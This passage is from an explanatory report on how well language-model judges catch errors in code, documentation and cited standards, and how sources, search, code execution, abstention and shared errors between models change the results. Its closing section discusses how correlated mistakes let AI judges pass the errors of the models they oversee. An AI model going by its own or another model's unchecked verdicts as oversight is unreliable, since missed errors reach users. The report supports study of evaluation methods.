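| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 14.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 8.8% | 19.3% |
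| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 28.9% |

When the models gave their verdict first, 11 of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. In total, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, accounted for 30 of the misses.

A low missed-error rate doesn't by itself show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that rejected everything would miss nothing. GPT-4.1 flagged 98% of the buggy modules but also 59% of the correct ones, so its warnings would be little use to an engineer. The best judges made few errors of either kind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, missed four bugs and raised two false alarms.

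Mahmud found three recurring causes of false alarms. Judges misapplied Verilog's rules, for example on how many bits a calculation uses. They enforced timing or reset requirements that were not in the specification, and they treated legal syntax from a newer version of the language as an error. All 12 models rejected one supposedly correct module, but in that case the official solution did not match the specification.

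**Real and seeded bugs.** Many benchmarks use seeded bugs, which researchers create by changing correct code, such as by swapping one operator for another. Mahmud included both a real bug and a seeded one for 42 designs. The judges missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 seeded ones (1.8%). A swapped operator may be easier to spot than a model's own mistake, which is part of code generated to look right. Tests with seeded bugs may therefore overstate how reliable a judge is.

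**Faulty labels.** The original collection had 120 pairs, and the judges appeared to miss a bug 118 times. An audit traced half of those misses (59) to six pairs in which the "buggy" module had no logic error. In three of them, an explicit delay made the module's output reach the simulated test too late. In the other three, the module differed from the correct version only in how the simulator handled it before the circuit's clock started. Removing the six pairs cut the overall missed-error rate from 8% to 4% and kept Mahmud from reporting a blind spot that did not exist.

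Some judges gave a verdict and then contradicted it in their explanation. For example, Gemma 4 called a module "correct", then explained that it was buggy because it implemented XOR (which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ) instead of XNOR (which outputs 1 when they are equal). Putting the reasoning before the verdict resolved all 15 such contradictions.

To find the cause of the improvement, Mahmud tested the order and the tracing instruction separately on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Asking for step-by-step tracing after the verdict made answers about three times as long but lowered accuracy by 1 point. Making both changes raised accuracy by 13 points.

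Some judges became more accurate overall but missed more errors. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 59% to 19%, but its missed-error rate rose from 2% to 9%. GPT-4.1 mini's missed-error rate rose from 3% to 14%. Gemma 4 became more accurate without missing more errors, and models that already reasoned at length changed little. A team should therefore measure both rates before and after changing the format, especially if a missed bug does more harm than a false alarm.

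For three models, Mahmud took five verdicts per module and used the majority. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. It changed little because all five verdicts agreed for about 93–94% of the modules. A judge that misunderstands a rule of Verilog will usually misunderstand it again, so repetition is a poor test of whether a verdict is right.

A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. One that rejects nearly everything will also reject most buggy code, whether or not it has found the bug. Mahmud had two other models compare the explanations for all 1,309 correct detections with the real defects, and a third model settled disagreements. A person then checked every explanation that the models considered false. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect, and the best judges almost always did. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but explained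 only 41% correctly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed valid syntax and never mentioned the reset, so an engineer who followed their advice would have changed the wrong line and left the bug in place.

The modules were only 6 to 134 lines long, and most came from a public benchmark whose solutions may have been in the models' training data. Real chip designs are much larger, so the low missed-error rates may not carry over to them.

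### Short Python and Java programs: how faulty labels inflated error rates

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that language models often judged correct Python programs to be wrong. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a written requirement and either a correct or a buggy program. One prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict. The longest asked for a verdict, then an explanation and a fix if the verdict was no.

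The longer prompt made most of the judges stricter. On the HumanEval problems, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from 26% to 73%, while its missed-error rate fell from 2% to zero. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48% described the logic as wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error, and another 14% added a requirement that was not in the task.

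In November 2026, Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The false-alarm rates were much lower, and they fell further as Farrag corrected the labels:

| Judges and labels | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, verdict with explanation and fix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original five models, original scoring | 41.9% | 60.7% |
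| Six newer models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels audited with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels also checked against the written requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs and scoring, so labels don't explain the drop between them. Newer models are a likely explanation, although the settings also differed. The last two rows include Java programs as well as Python, so corrected labels don't explain all of the remaining drop.

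#### Tests that never ran

Many of the programs came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of short Python exercises. Each published test had the same structure as this simplified example:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

These lines define a test but don't run it. Without a further line such as `check(sort_list)`, Python never runs the assertion, and any program that loads will pass. All 533 supposedly correct MBPP programs passed, and so did 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the 533 passed and none of the buggy ones did. The other 26 had been wrongly labeled as correct, which the published tests could not have revealed.

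Duplicates made the problem worse. The 533 pairs covered only 91 different exercises, so each correct program appeared about six times on average. The data set labelled eight faulty programs as correct, and these appeared 46 times in total. Each time a judge rightly rejected one, the rejection was counted as a false alarm.

Some incorrect labels also counted correct judgments as missed errors. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs would not run, mostly because of wrong indentation, which the prompts told the judges to ignore. In 28 cases, the program appeared to be correct once its indentation was restored, so a judge that followed the instructions and accepted it was counted as missing an error. With the original labels, the judges seemed to miss 6.8% of buggy programs on the short prompt. After the labels were corrected, they missed 1.0% on the short prompt and 0.8% on the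 longer one.

#### Defects that the audit missed

Farrag first audited the labels by running each program against the strongest public tests available. Later checks against the written requirements found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit as correct. Many were Java translations with faults such as integer overflow, where a number exceeds the largest value its type can hold. In 29 of the 79 programs, the only defect appeared at such a numeric limit.

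Judges had often been right to reject these programs. Of 39 defects found in one round of checking, a judge had already named 29. This explains much of the fall in the false-alarm rate, but it also weakens the claim that judges miss only 1% of bugs, because that figure covers planted or recorded bugs, not the defects hidden in the supposedly correct programs.

The published counts suggest that, with the longer prompt, the six judges accepted programs with those hidden defects roughly 40% of the time. The judges rejected programs labelled correct 406 times and proposed a fix each time. Of those rejections, 121 concerned programs with no proven defect. The other 285 concerned the 79 defective programs, on which the judges gave about 474 verdicts in total. The true acceptance rate may be higher, because Farrag looked for such defects mainly in programs that at least one judge had rejected.

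Faulty labels can also make a lenient judge look accurate. On the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 3.8% of the 424 programs labelled correct when given the longer prompt, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Opus's rate was low partly because it missed real defects. It rejected only about 16 programs, so it must have accepted at least 63 of the 79 defective ones. Excluding programs that fail only at a numeric limit leaves 50 defective programs, of which it accepted at least 34.

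#### What the longer prompt is worth

Asking the model for an explanation and a fix raised the false alarm rate by 2.2 percentage points on the fully corrected labels, but it gives the developer something to check. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor. Its explanation showed that `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which then calls itself with the same numbers forever. Its proposed fix passed the tests.

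Farrag estimates that either prompt would catch an average of 9.9 of the 10 buggy programs in a set of 100. The short prompt would also reject 3.3 correct programs and the longer one 5.3, so about a third of the longer prompt's rejections would be wrong. When judges correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests for that task, and 85% passed on the strongest test suites. Applying the judges' fixes without testing them is risky, because 35 of the 121 fixes for programs with no proven defect failed the tests or did not run.

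Both prompts asked for the verdict before any explanation. Mahmud's results suggest that putting the explanation first might have reduced the extra false alarms, but neither Jin and Chen nor Farrag tested that order.

### Documentation and basic checks

Technical prose is harder to score than code because an answer can be correct but incomplete, or useful despite a small error. In *Generative AI for Technical Writing* (2025), de Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen compared how a professional technical writer and a GPT-4 judge rated 72 answers from a Nokia chatbot about Network as Code, a product that lets programmers control features of a mobile network. The judge had a reference text from the documentation.

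The two sets of ratings had a weak to moderate association of 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. The statistical method adjusted for other measures and shrank weak links towards zero, so a simple correlation might have been higher. The writer used the whole range from 0 to 1, but the judge gave almost every answer either 0.25 or 0.75.

One question asked for an example of attaching a device to a network slice, a part of a network reserved for a particular use. The writer gave the answer a full score of 1.0. The judge called it "relevant to the question and correct" but gave it 0.25 because it omitted a detail in the reference text, that the slice must already be active. The writer did not treat that detail as essential. The judge also misapplied its scoring instructions, which assigned 0.75 to relevant and correct answers and 0.25 to answers with major errors.

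This is weak evidence about current judges. GPT-4 is an old model, only one person rated the answers, and the 72 answers came from 12 prompts. The writer and the judge also used different scales. De Souza and colleagues compared overall scores and did not count how many false statements the judge missed, so the low association may come from disagreement about how complete the answers were.

The case for using judges on basic checks is stronger. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general-purpose models on 534 items with human labels. The best, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision and recall, so a judge with 96% on both would get this score. Several open-weight models with at least 32 billion parameters also did well, so a team can run a capable judge on its own hardware.

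However, most of the items asked whether a text was harmful, illegal or otherwise undesirable. Only 68 concerned factual correctness, and the judge had a reference answer for those. One person labelled all the items, so the scores depend on how that person interpreted each category.

Biskupski and Kleber also asked some models to review their own verdicts and correct mistakes. Nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse, although the drop for GPT-4o was only 0.01. Asking the same judge again, for a new verdict or a review of the old one, therefore does not replace new evidence.

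### When judges still miss errors

Small judges can pass many wrong programs, especially on hard problems. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that when judging solutions to contest problems without a reference answer, Qwen3-8B accepted 26% of the wrong programs and Gemma 3 12B accepted 60%. Three judges, including a still smaller model, all accepted the same 16% of wrong programs, so requiring unanimous approval would still have let those programs through.

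*SLMJury* (2026) evaluates small language models as judges on tasks such as mathematics and general reasoning. Of the mistakes made by the three best judges, 60–65% were acceptances of wrong answers, so the tendency to reject too much doesn't hold for every judge and task. The percentage depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the judges missed an error.

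Stronger judges have trouble with difficult cases too. Mahmud separately examined the 22 hardware pairs on which at least half of the models made a mistake. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the two best judges overall, missed 4 of those 22 bugs, and these were the only bugs it missed in the whole benchmark. That rate overstates its usual error rate, since the pairs were selected based on the models' own mistakes. But it shows that an average over many easy cases can hide where a judge is weak.

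The most important difference is the information the judge has. In the Verilog and Python tests, it had the complete program and a description of what the program should do, so finding most of the bugs required only knowledge of the language and careful reasoning. Those are not enough to spot an invented name, and gpt-5-mini missed many of the faulty Android patches when it didn't have the full specification.

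None of these code studies tested claims such as "Helm 4 always uses server-side apply for upgrades." The low missed-error rates come from capable judges comparing short code with a clear specification, so they are not a good reason to trust the same judges on defaults, versions or names they cannot look up.

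## What a judge must be shown: sources, search results and code execution

Suppose an answer states that a program drops a connection after 30 seconds. The answer is right if the project's settings file sets the limit to 30 and wrong if it sets the limit to 60. A judge given only the answer cannot distinguish these cases unless it learned the setting in training, so its verdict will be wrong in one of them. It may have learned the default of a popular library, but not the settings of a private project or a change made after its training.

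A stricter prompt doesn't solve this. If neither the text nor the judge's memory helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, a judge that flags a share *q* of all answers will, on average, flag that same share of the right ones and of the wrong ones. Its false-alarm rate is then *q* and its missed-error rate is 1 − *q*, so the two add up to 100%. Stricter instructions raise *q*, which lowers the missed-error rate and raises the false-alarm rate by the same amount.

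Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), all at the company Hosho, give a precise condition for what a judge needs in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Let *w* be the facts that an answer depends on, and let *a*(*y*, *w*) be whether answer *y* is acceptable given those facts. The judge sees an extract of the facts, *h*(*w*). The extract is adequate if *h*(*w*) = *h*(*w*′) implies *a*(*y*, *w*) = *a*(*y*, *w*′) for every answer *y*. In other words, two situations may look the same to the judge only if the same verdict is right in both. An empty extract fails this condition, but the judge doesn't need every fact. For the claim about the connection, one line of the settings file is enough.

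In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that they did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in any of three attempts, understandably, since declining to guess is usually good practice. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot.

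### Rejecting names that are newer than the judge's knowledge

Relying on memory can also make a judge reject correct work. Agents4Science was an October 2025 conference for research done mainly by AI systems, with AI reviewers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, audited the code behind one submission, a system that generates fake research papers to see whether language-model reviewers accept them. The code's settings listed the OpenAI models `gpt-5`, `gpt-4.1`, `o3` and `o4-mini`. According to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), these names "do not exist in OpenAI's public API as of January 2025". The auditor rated this a critical problem and advised the conference's reviewers to ask whether the names were typos.

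The audit took place on 14 October 2025, and OpenAI had released all four models between April and August of that year. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference used GPT-5 as one of its three AI reviewers. The auditor seems to have treated its knowledge cutoff as the current date. It also argued that `o3` and `o4-mini` don't follow OpenAI's naming conventions, so these real names looked invented. Invented names often follow the usual pattern, which makes them look real.

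The submission did lack experimental results and scripts for computing the paper's statistics, so the auditor might have rated it high-risk anyway. But the supposedly fictional models were one of its main reasons for doubting that anyone could reproduce the work, and a quick check of OpenAI's list of current models would have shown whether they existed.

### The same judge with and without the source

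Kumar and colleagues measured how much the missing material matters by having judges assess the same outputs with and without the source. The model, the instructions and the scoring stayed the same. They used seven public data sets with existing labels or answer keys, so they did not have to decide for themselves what counted as an error.

The clearest result comes from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 56.5% and 58.7% when they were given only the claim, and between 77.5% and 79.5% when they were also given the document.

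A better judge did not make up for the missing document. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but without the document all three models were within 2.2 percentage points of each other. On a separate set of answers written from retrieved passages, Opus had an F1 score of 0.217 without the passages, while the weakest judge scored 0.336 with them. Three models are too few to show that no judge could do better from memory, and a model that knew the subject well would probably gain less from the source.

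A judge that can't see the source may flag most sentences, including correct ones. On sentences from news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty ones and 31% of the correct ones. A team that measured only missed errors would have concluded that the article made the judge worse.

Before scoring, the researchers rated 49 types of error by how much of the evidence was outside the text. Showing the judge the source raised recall by an average of 21 percentage points for errors whose evidence was entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points for errors visible in the text itself. Part of this pattern comes from two sets of translations out of English, where seeing the original sentence made the judge less accurate. Still, the pattern is consistent with a judge often being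 able to find faulty logic by reading the code, but not a wrong default.

A judge may not use the source well even when it has it. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.0%. The material contained the proof, but the judge apparently could not find it or connect it to the claim.

### Choosing what to show

A judge seems to need only a small part of the source. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave it just the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the text. Recall was 90.8%, compared with 92.7% when the judge had the whole source, and false alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When they instead gave the judge everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

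For a claim about a pandas parameter, showing the judge only that parameter's entry may therefore work nearly as well as showing it the whole manual. This depends on selecting the right passages. If the parameter's removal is recorded only on a separate page, the entry alone would make an outdated claim look correct.

Giving a judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. When the judge received the source for a different answer, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right source did much less harm, lowering recall by 2 to 5 points. In technical work, a more likely mistake is to supply documentation for the wrong version, which the experiment did not cover. This mistake may be harder for the judge to notice, because most of the page will match the answer.

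Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint helped a little. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a point. Citations also save human reviewers time because they can go straight to the cited sentence. Asking the judge to restate the source in its own words before judging made it less accurate.

Many teams already have a reference answer for each test question and may want to use it in place of the source. Whether that works depends on how many different answers are acceptable. The table gives Gemini's balanced accuracy on two tasks.

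| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither source nor reference answer | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference answer only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Source and reference answer | 61.8% | 90.3% |

Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so a judge that checks one against the other will flag correct sentences that the reference summary omits. The judge did this even when it also had the article. Its false-alarm rate rose from 31% with the article alone to 70% with the article and the reference summary. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge compared the two summaries because that is easier than searching the article, but they did not test this. The GPT-4 judge of Nokia's chatbot similarly marked down a correct answer for omitting a detail that was in the judge's reference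 text.

A reference helps when a question has only one right answer, such as the default value of a setting. Part of the high score in the table is automatic, because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference. Advice on how to structure a program or diagnose a crash is more like the summaries. For such advice, it is safer to show the judge the documentation or the logs and list the requirements separately.

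### Acting on a judge's complaints

Some systems send a judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the answer and ask for a revision. This can make the answer worse if the judge lacks the necessary information. Kumar and colleagues tested this process on 1,080 responses to prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. The judge reported defects, the model revised its response, and the program counted how many requirements the new version met. They ran the same test on questions with known answers and on arithmetic problems.

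| After one revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No complaints, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Complaints from a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Correct report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

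On the first task, the uninformed judge's complaints led the model to fix 90 requirements but break 331 that it had already met. When the model was only told to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 broke as side effects of other changes. In a three-round test on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after the first round, 71% after the second and 68% after the third.

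That judge saw only the response and not the prompt, which is an unusually severe limitation. The researchers therefore ran a version in which it saw the user's request without the specific requirements, as if these were in a separate system prompt. One round of revision still lowered the score by 8 points. On the question-answering task, the judge saw the question and lacked only the source material, which is common in practice. The loss there was small, and the researchers could not distinguish it from the loss caused by just asking for a revision.

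An informed judge did not always help. Gemini's complaints about arithmetic were so unreliable that the solutions got slightly worse, even though it was given the problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the results on all three tasks when it had the source and harmed them when it didn't. The revising models were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a stronger model might reject more of the false complaints.

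Kumar and colleagues predicted that judges with the source would do better than judges without it, and that prediction held up. Several other results in the study are less certain. The researchers wrote down numerical predictions before most of the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the standard they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most predictions that turned their theory into exact quantities failed. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them.

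The tasks were mostly summaries, translations, general questions, arithmetic and following instructions, and hardly any outputs were technical advice. The general argument applies equally to claims about Helm and claims about a news article, but the size of the benefit could be quite different. Judges may remember more about popular software than about the events in a particular article. They may also find reference pages harder to use than short passages of prose.

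### When the judge trusts an incomplete record

An experiment on internet standards is closer to the problem of outdated technical advice. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes these standards as numbered documents called RFCs. The official index records when a new RFC replaces an old one, so anyone can look up whether a cited RFC was still in force on a given date. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) used 48 such replacements to test what a judge does when the record it receives has gaps.

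Each question asked which document specified a subject on a certain date. RFC 5321, for example, replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email in 2008. Citing RFC 2821 is therefore wrong for a date in 2015. The researchers paired each wrong citation with three correct ones, which act as controls:

| Correct answer | Example | Judge that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the newer document | RFC 5321 for 2015 | One that objects to everything |
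| Cites the older document for a date before its replacement | RFC 2821 for 2005 | One that objects to old documents without comparing dates |
| Cites an older document that a newer one has updated but not replaced | RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 updates | One that objects whenever a newer document on the subject exists |

In a preliminary test, the control with the earlier date showed that Qwen 2.5 32B flagged most answers whether or not they were correct. It caught 42 of 48 replaced citations but also flagged 43 of 48 answers that were correct on the date in question.

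In the main test, four judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the cited document and the one that had replaced it. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. They counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason.

When given a correct line from the official record, three of the judges caught all 48 errors and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A simple lookup in the same record would also catch all 48, so the researchers tested what the judges added by deleting half of the replacements from the record. For these 24 cases, the judge received a line stating that the old document was "in force", although the documents still suggested otherwise. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught.

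| Judge | Documents only | Record line: "in force" | Record line: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini's correct catches fell from 23 to one, and it passed the other 23 answers without comment. The researchers made a second random choice of which replacements to delete and saw the same kind of drop, so the result did not depend on which ones they deleted. However, the two choices overlapped, so the finding is based on 36 different replacements.

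Changing the line to the accurate "no replacement recorded" made little difference. The judges treated missing information as evidence that nothing had changed. Similarly, a judge checking technical advice against incomplete release notes might pass the outdated `error_bad_lines` because the notes don't mention its removal. A gap in a symbol table built from documentation has the opposite effect, making a valid name look invented.

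A warning that the record might omit replacements brought Gemini and GPT-5.5 back to about the level they had reached with the documents alone. Claude also recovered, but there were too few cases for the improvement to be statistically significant. Gemma recovered less than half of what it had lost.

The warning also brought back false alarms. From the documents alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 older documents that a newer one had only updated. Adding the record line, which correctly listed them as in force, reduced this to none, and adding the warning raised it back to 8. Gemini went from 6 to none and back to 6. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the documents alone. If they had weighed the record against the documents case by case, the warning should not have led them to reject correct entries.

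Some of those false alarms are debatable. All four judges flagged the citation of RFC 6810, which describes how routers receive certain security data. RFC 8210 defines a newer version of the same protocol, so a reader could reasonably prefer a citation of RFC 8210, even though RFC 6810 remains in force.

The reply format explains some of the unreported errors. In an extra test, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record conflicted with the documents. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, which suggests that it had often detected the problem but had no way to report it. GPT-5.5 used the option twice, Gemma three times and Claude never. A team that gives its judge a record can easily add such an option, but on these results it can't count on the judge to use it.

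The RFC documents may also have made the task easier than usual. New RFCs often repeat the title and much of the abstract of the ones they replace, and the judges seem to have treated this resemblance as a sign of replacement. When the titles differed, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 errors from the documents alone, and Claude caught 7. Other technical documents may not offer this clue. For example, a library's migration guide may look nothing like the page it replaces.

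### Letting the judge search and run code

A team can let the judge look for material itself instead of choosing it in advance. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Cambridge and Apple to compare two answers. A language model first decides which tools suit the answers. One tool splits the text into claims and searches the web for each, while two others run code to test programs and calculations. A model then uses the results to choose the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary judge.

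The researchers tested GPT-4o as a judge on pairs of long factual answers, inserting errors into one answer in each pair. With a simple prompt, the tools raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%. With a more elaborate prompt that asked the judge to write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without tools and 80% with them. Much of the improvement was therefore available from a better prompt alone.

Running code made a bigger difference on hard programming problems. Judges had to choose between a correct solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, they chose the correct one 26–42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and they seem to have preferred GPT-4's writing style. With tools, accuracy rose to about 72%, even for judges that had done badly before.

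On easy programming problems, GPT-4-class judges were right more than 97% of the time without tools. Adding tools lowered their accuracy by up to 9%, perhaps because running the code introduced errors. Results on arithmetic were mixed. In 9 of the 30 failures the researchers inspected on general tasks, the system had picked the wrong tool. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

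A judge that uses search can also be misled by a web page that is wrong. The system relies on a language model to interpret the search results and does not check whether the pages are right. For a technical claim, an old forum post may rank above the current documentation, so a team can reduce the risk by restricting the search to official sites. Failed searches are also hard to interpret. Agents4Science used a web search to check the references in all 253 complete submissions, and Bianchi and colleagues report that only about 44% of the submissions had no suspicious references. But the check flagged any reference it could not match, which could include a real paper that the search missed.

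#### Training a judge to use code

Access to a tool helps little if the judge doesn't use it well. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two letters had to be entirely in capitals and contain the character O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, judging by reading, counted 23 in one letter and 20 in the other, then preferred the letter with 20 on the grounds that it had more. The paper's judge wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 and 60 and showed that the second letter was not all in capitals.

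When Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B run Python, its accuracy in comparing programs on CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, fell from 60.8% to 54.9%. They then trained the model on about 26,000 examples with known preferences. A correct verdict earned the full reward only if the reply had the right format and its code ran without errors in at most three attempts. Other correct verdicts earned a tenth of the reward. The trained model, TIR-Judge, scored 69–70% on the same benchmark.

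The researchers also trained a version without code execution on the same examples. The version with code was better at reasoning tasks and at checking whether a text followed instructions, but slightly worse at judging conversation and safety. Part of the gain over the original model therefore comes from running code, not just from the extra training.

Even for a stronger model, code execution helps with some tasks more than others. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 75.0% to 84.0% at judging whether texts followed precise instructions, but stayed at about 66% on CodeJudgeBench. One likely reason is that a program can count letters without further information, but to test a solution to a contest problem, the judge must work out the correct output for each test case. If it misunderstands the problem, its tests will be wrong too. Current models have had much more practice with tools than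 those of 2025, so inexperience with tools probably hurts them less, but they still need correct expected outputs to test against.

Like a human reviewer, a judge that runs code needs the same library versions as the user. Execution gives it no information about a library it can't install.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, combine this with web search. The judge first assesses an answer from memory. If it is confident enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise the system adds the top three web search results to the prompt, and the judge tries again. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system leaves the case for a person.

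The system measures the judge's uncertainty as entropy, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the judge assigns to its verdict. Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the judge is evenly split, and drops to about 0.06 when *p* is 99%. The system uses separate cut-offs for the verdict from memory and the verdict after a search.

The researchers set the two cut-offs using a sample of answers whose correctness they already know. They choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the error rate among accepted verdicts below a set limit. Because a small sample can have few errors by luck, they compare the limit with an upper bound that the true error rate should exceed at most 5% of the time. For a limit of 5%, a sample with no errors needs at least 59 accepted verdicts, and a sample with one error needs at least 93.

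The test used general-knowledge questions and four small judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the limit in every combination of judge, data set and answering model. Searching greatly increased the number of usable verdicts. With a 20% error limit, Qwen3-8B could give a verdict on 7% of the answers in one data set from memory, and on 82% when it could also search.

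A 20% error rate would be far too high for commands that run on a live server, but stricter limits left people to check most of the answers. At a limit of 5%, no judge accepted more than 21% of the answers in any data set, and judges accepted almost none in most cases. Search results made the judge less certain in 14–29% of cases.

The guarantee holds only if the new answers resemble the sample, so a team that calibrates on questions about one library can't assume that the same cut-offs will work for another. Strictly speaking, it also covers only a pair of cut-offs chosen in advance, though the researchers offer a more cautious calculation for when many pairs have been tried. Their labels came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference, so mistakes in those labels affect the measured error rates.

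The limit also applies to missed errors and false alarms combined. If fabrications are as rare as in Liu and colleagues' documentation patches (6.1%), a judge that confidently passed every answer would meet a 10% limit.

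## How shared mistakes and writing style mislead judges

Giving a judge the right documents prevents many errors, but the judge still interprets those documents using what it learned in training. In the Verilog tests, for example, judges had the whole module and its specification but still misapplied the language's rules. If the model that wrote an answer learned the same wrong rule, the judge will probably approve the mistake. Judges can also give too much weight to features that have little to do with correctness, such as a confident tone or a claim that the code follows expert advice.

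### When writer and judge are wrong about the same things

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about software and gets 20 wrong. A judge that would also get 20 wrong approves each answer that matches its own. The number of errors it catches depends on how far the two models' mistakes overlap:

| Outcome | Errors independent | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answer, judge rejects it | 16 | 10 |
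| Wrong answer, judge approves it | 4 | 10 |
| Right answer, judge approves it | 64 | 70 |
| Right answer, judge rejects it | 16 | 10 |
| Correct verdicts in total | 80 | 80 |

If the judge's errors are independent of the writer's, the judge misses 4 of the writer's 20 errors, or 20%. If half of their errors coincide, it misses 10, or 50%. Its overall accuracy stays at 80% because it also raises fewer false alarms, so a team that looked only at accuracy would not notice the difference.

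Language models share more mistakes than chance would explain. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Those baselines are probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer also count as sharing an error.

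Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure compares their observed agreement *o* with the agreement *e* expected if their errors were independent:

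(*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

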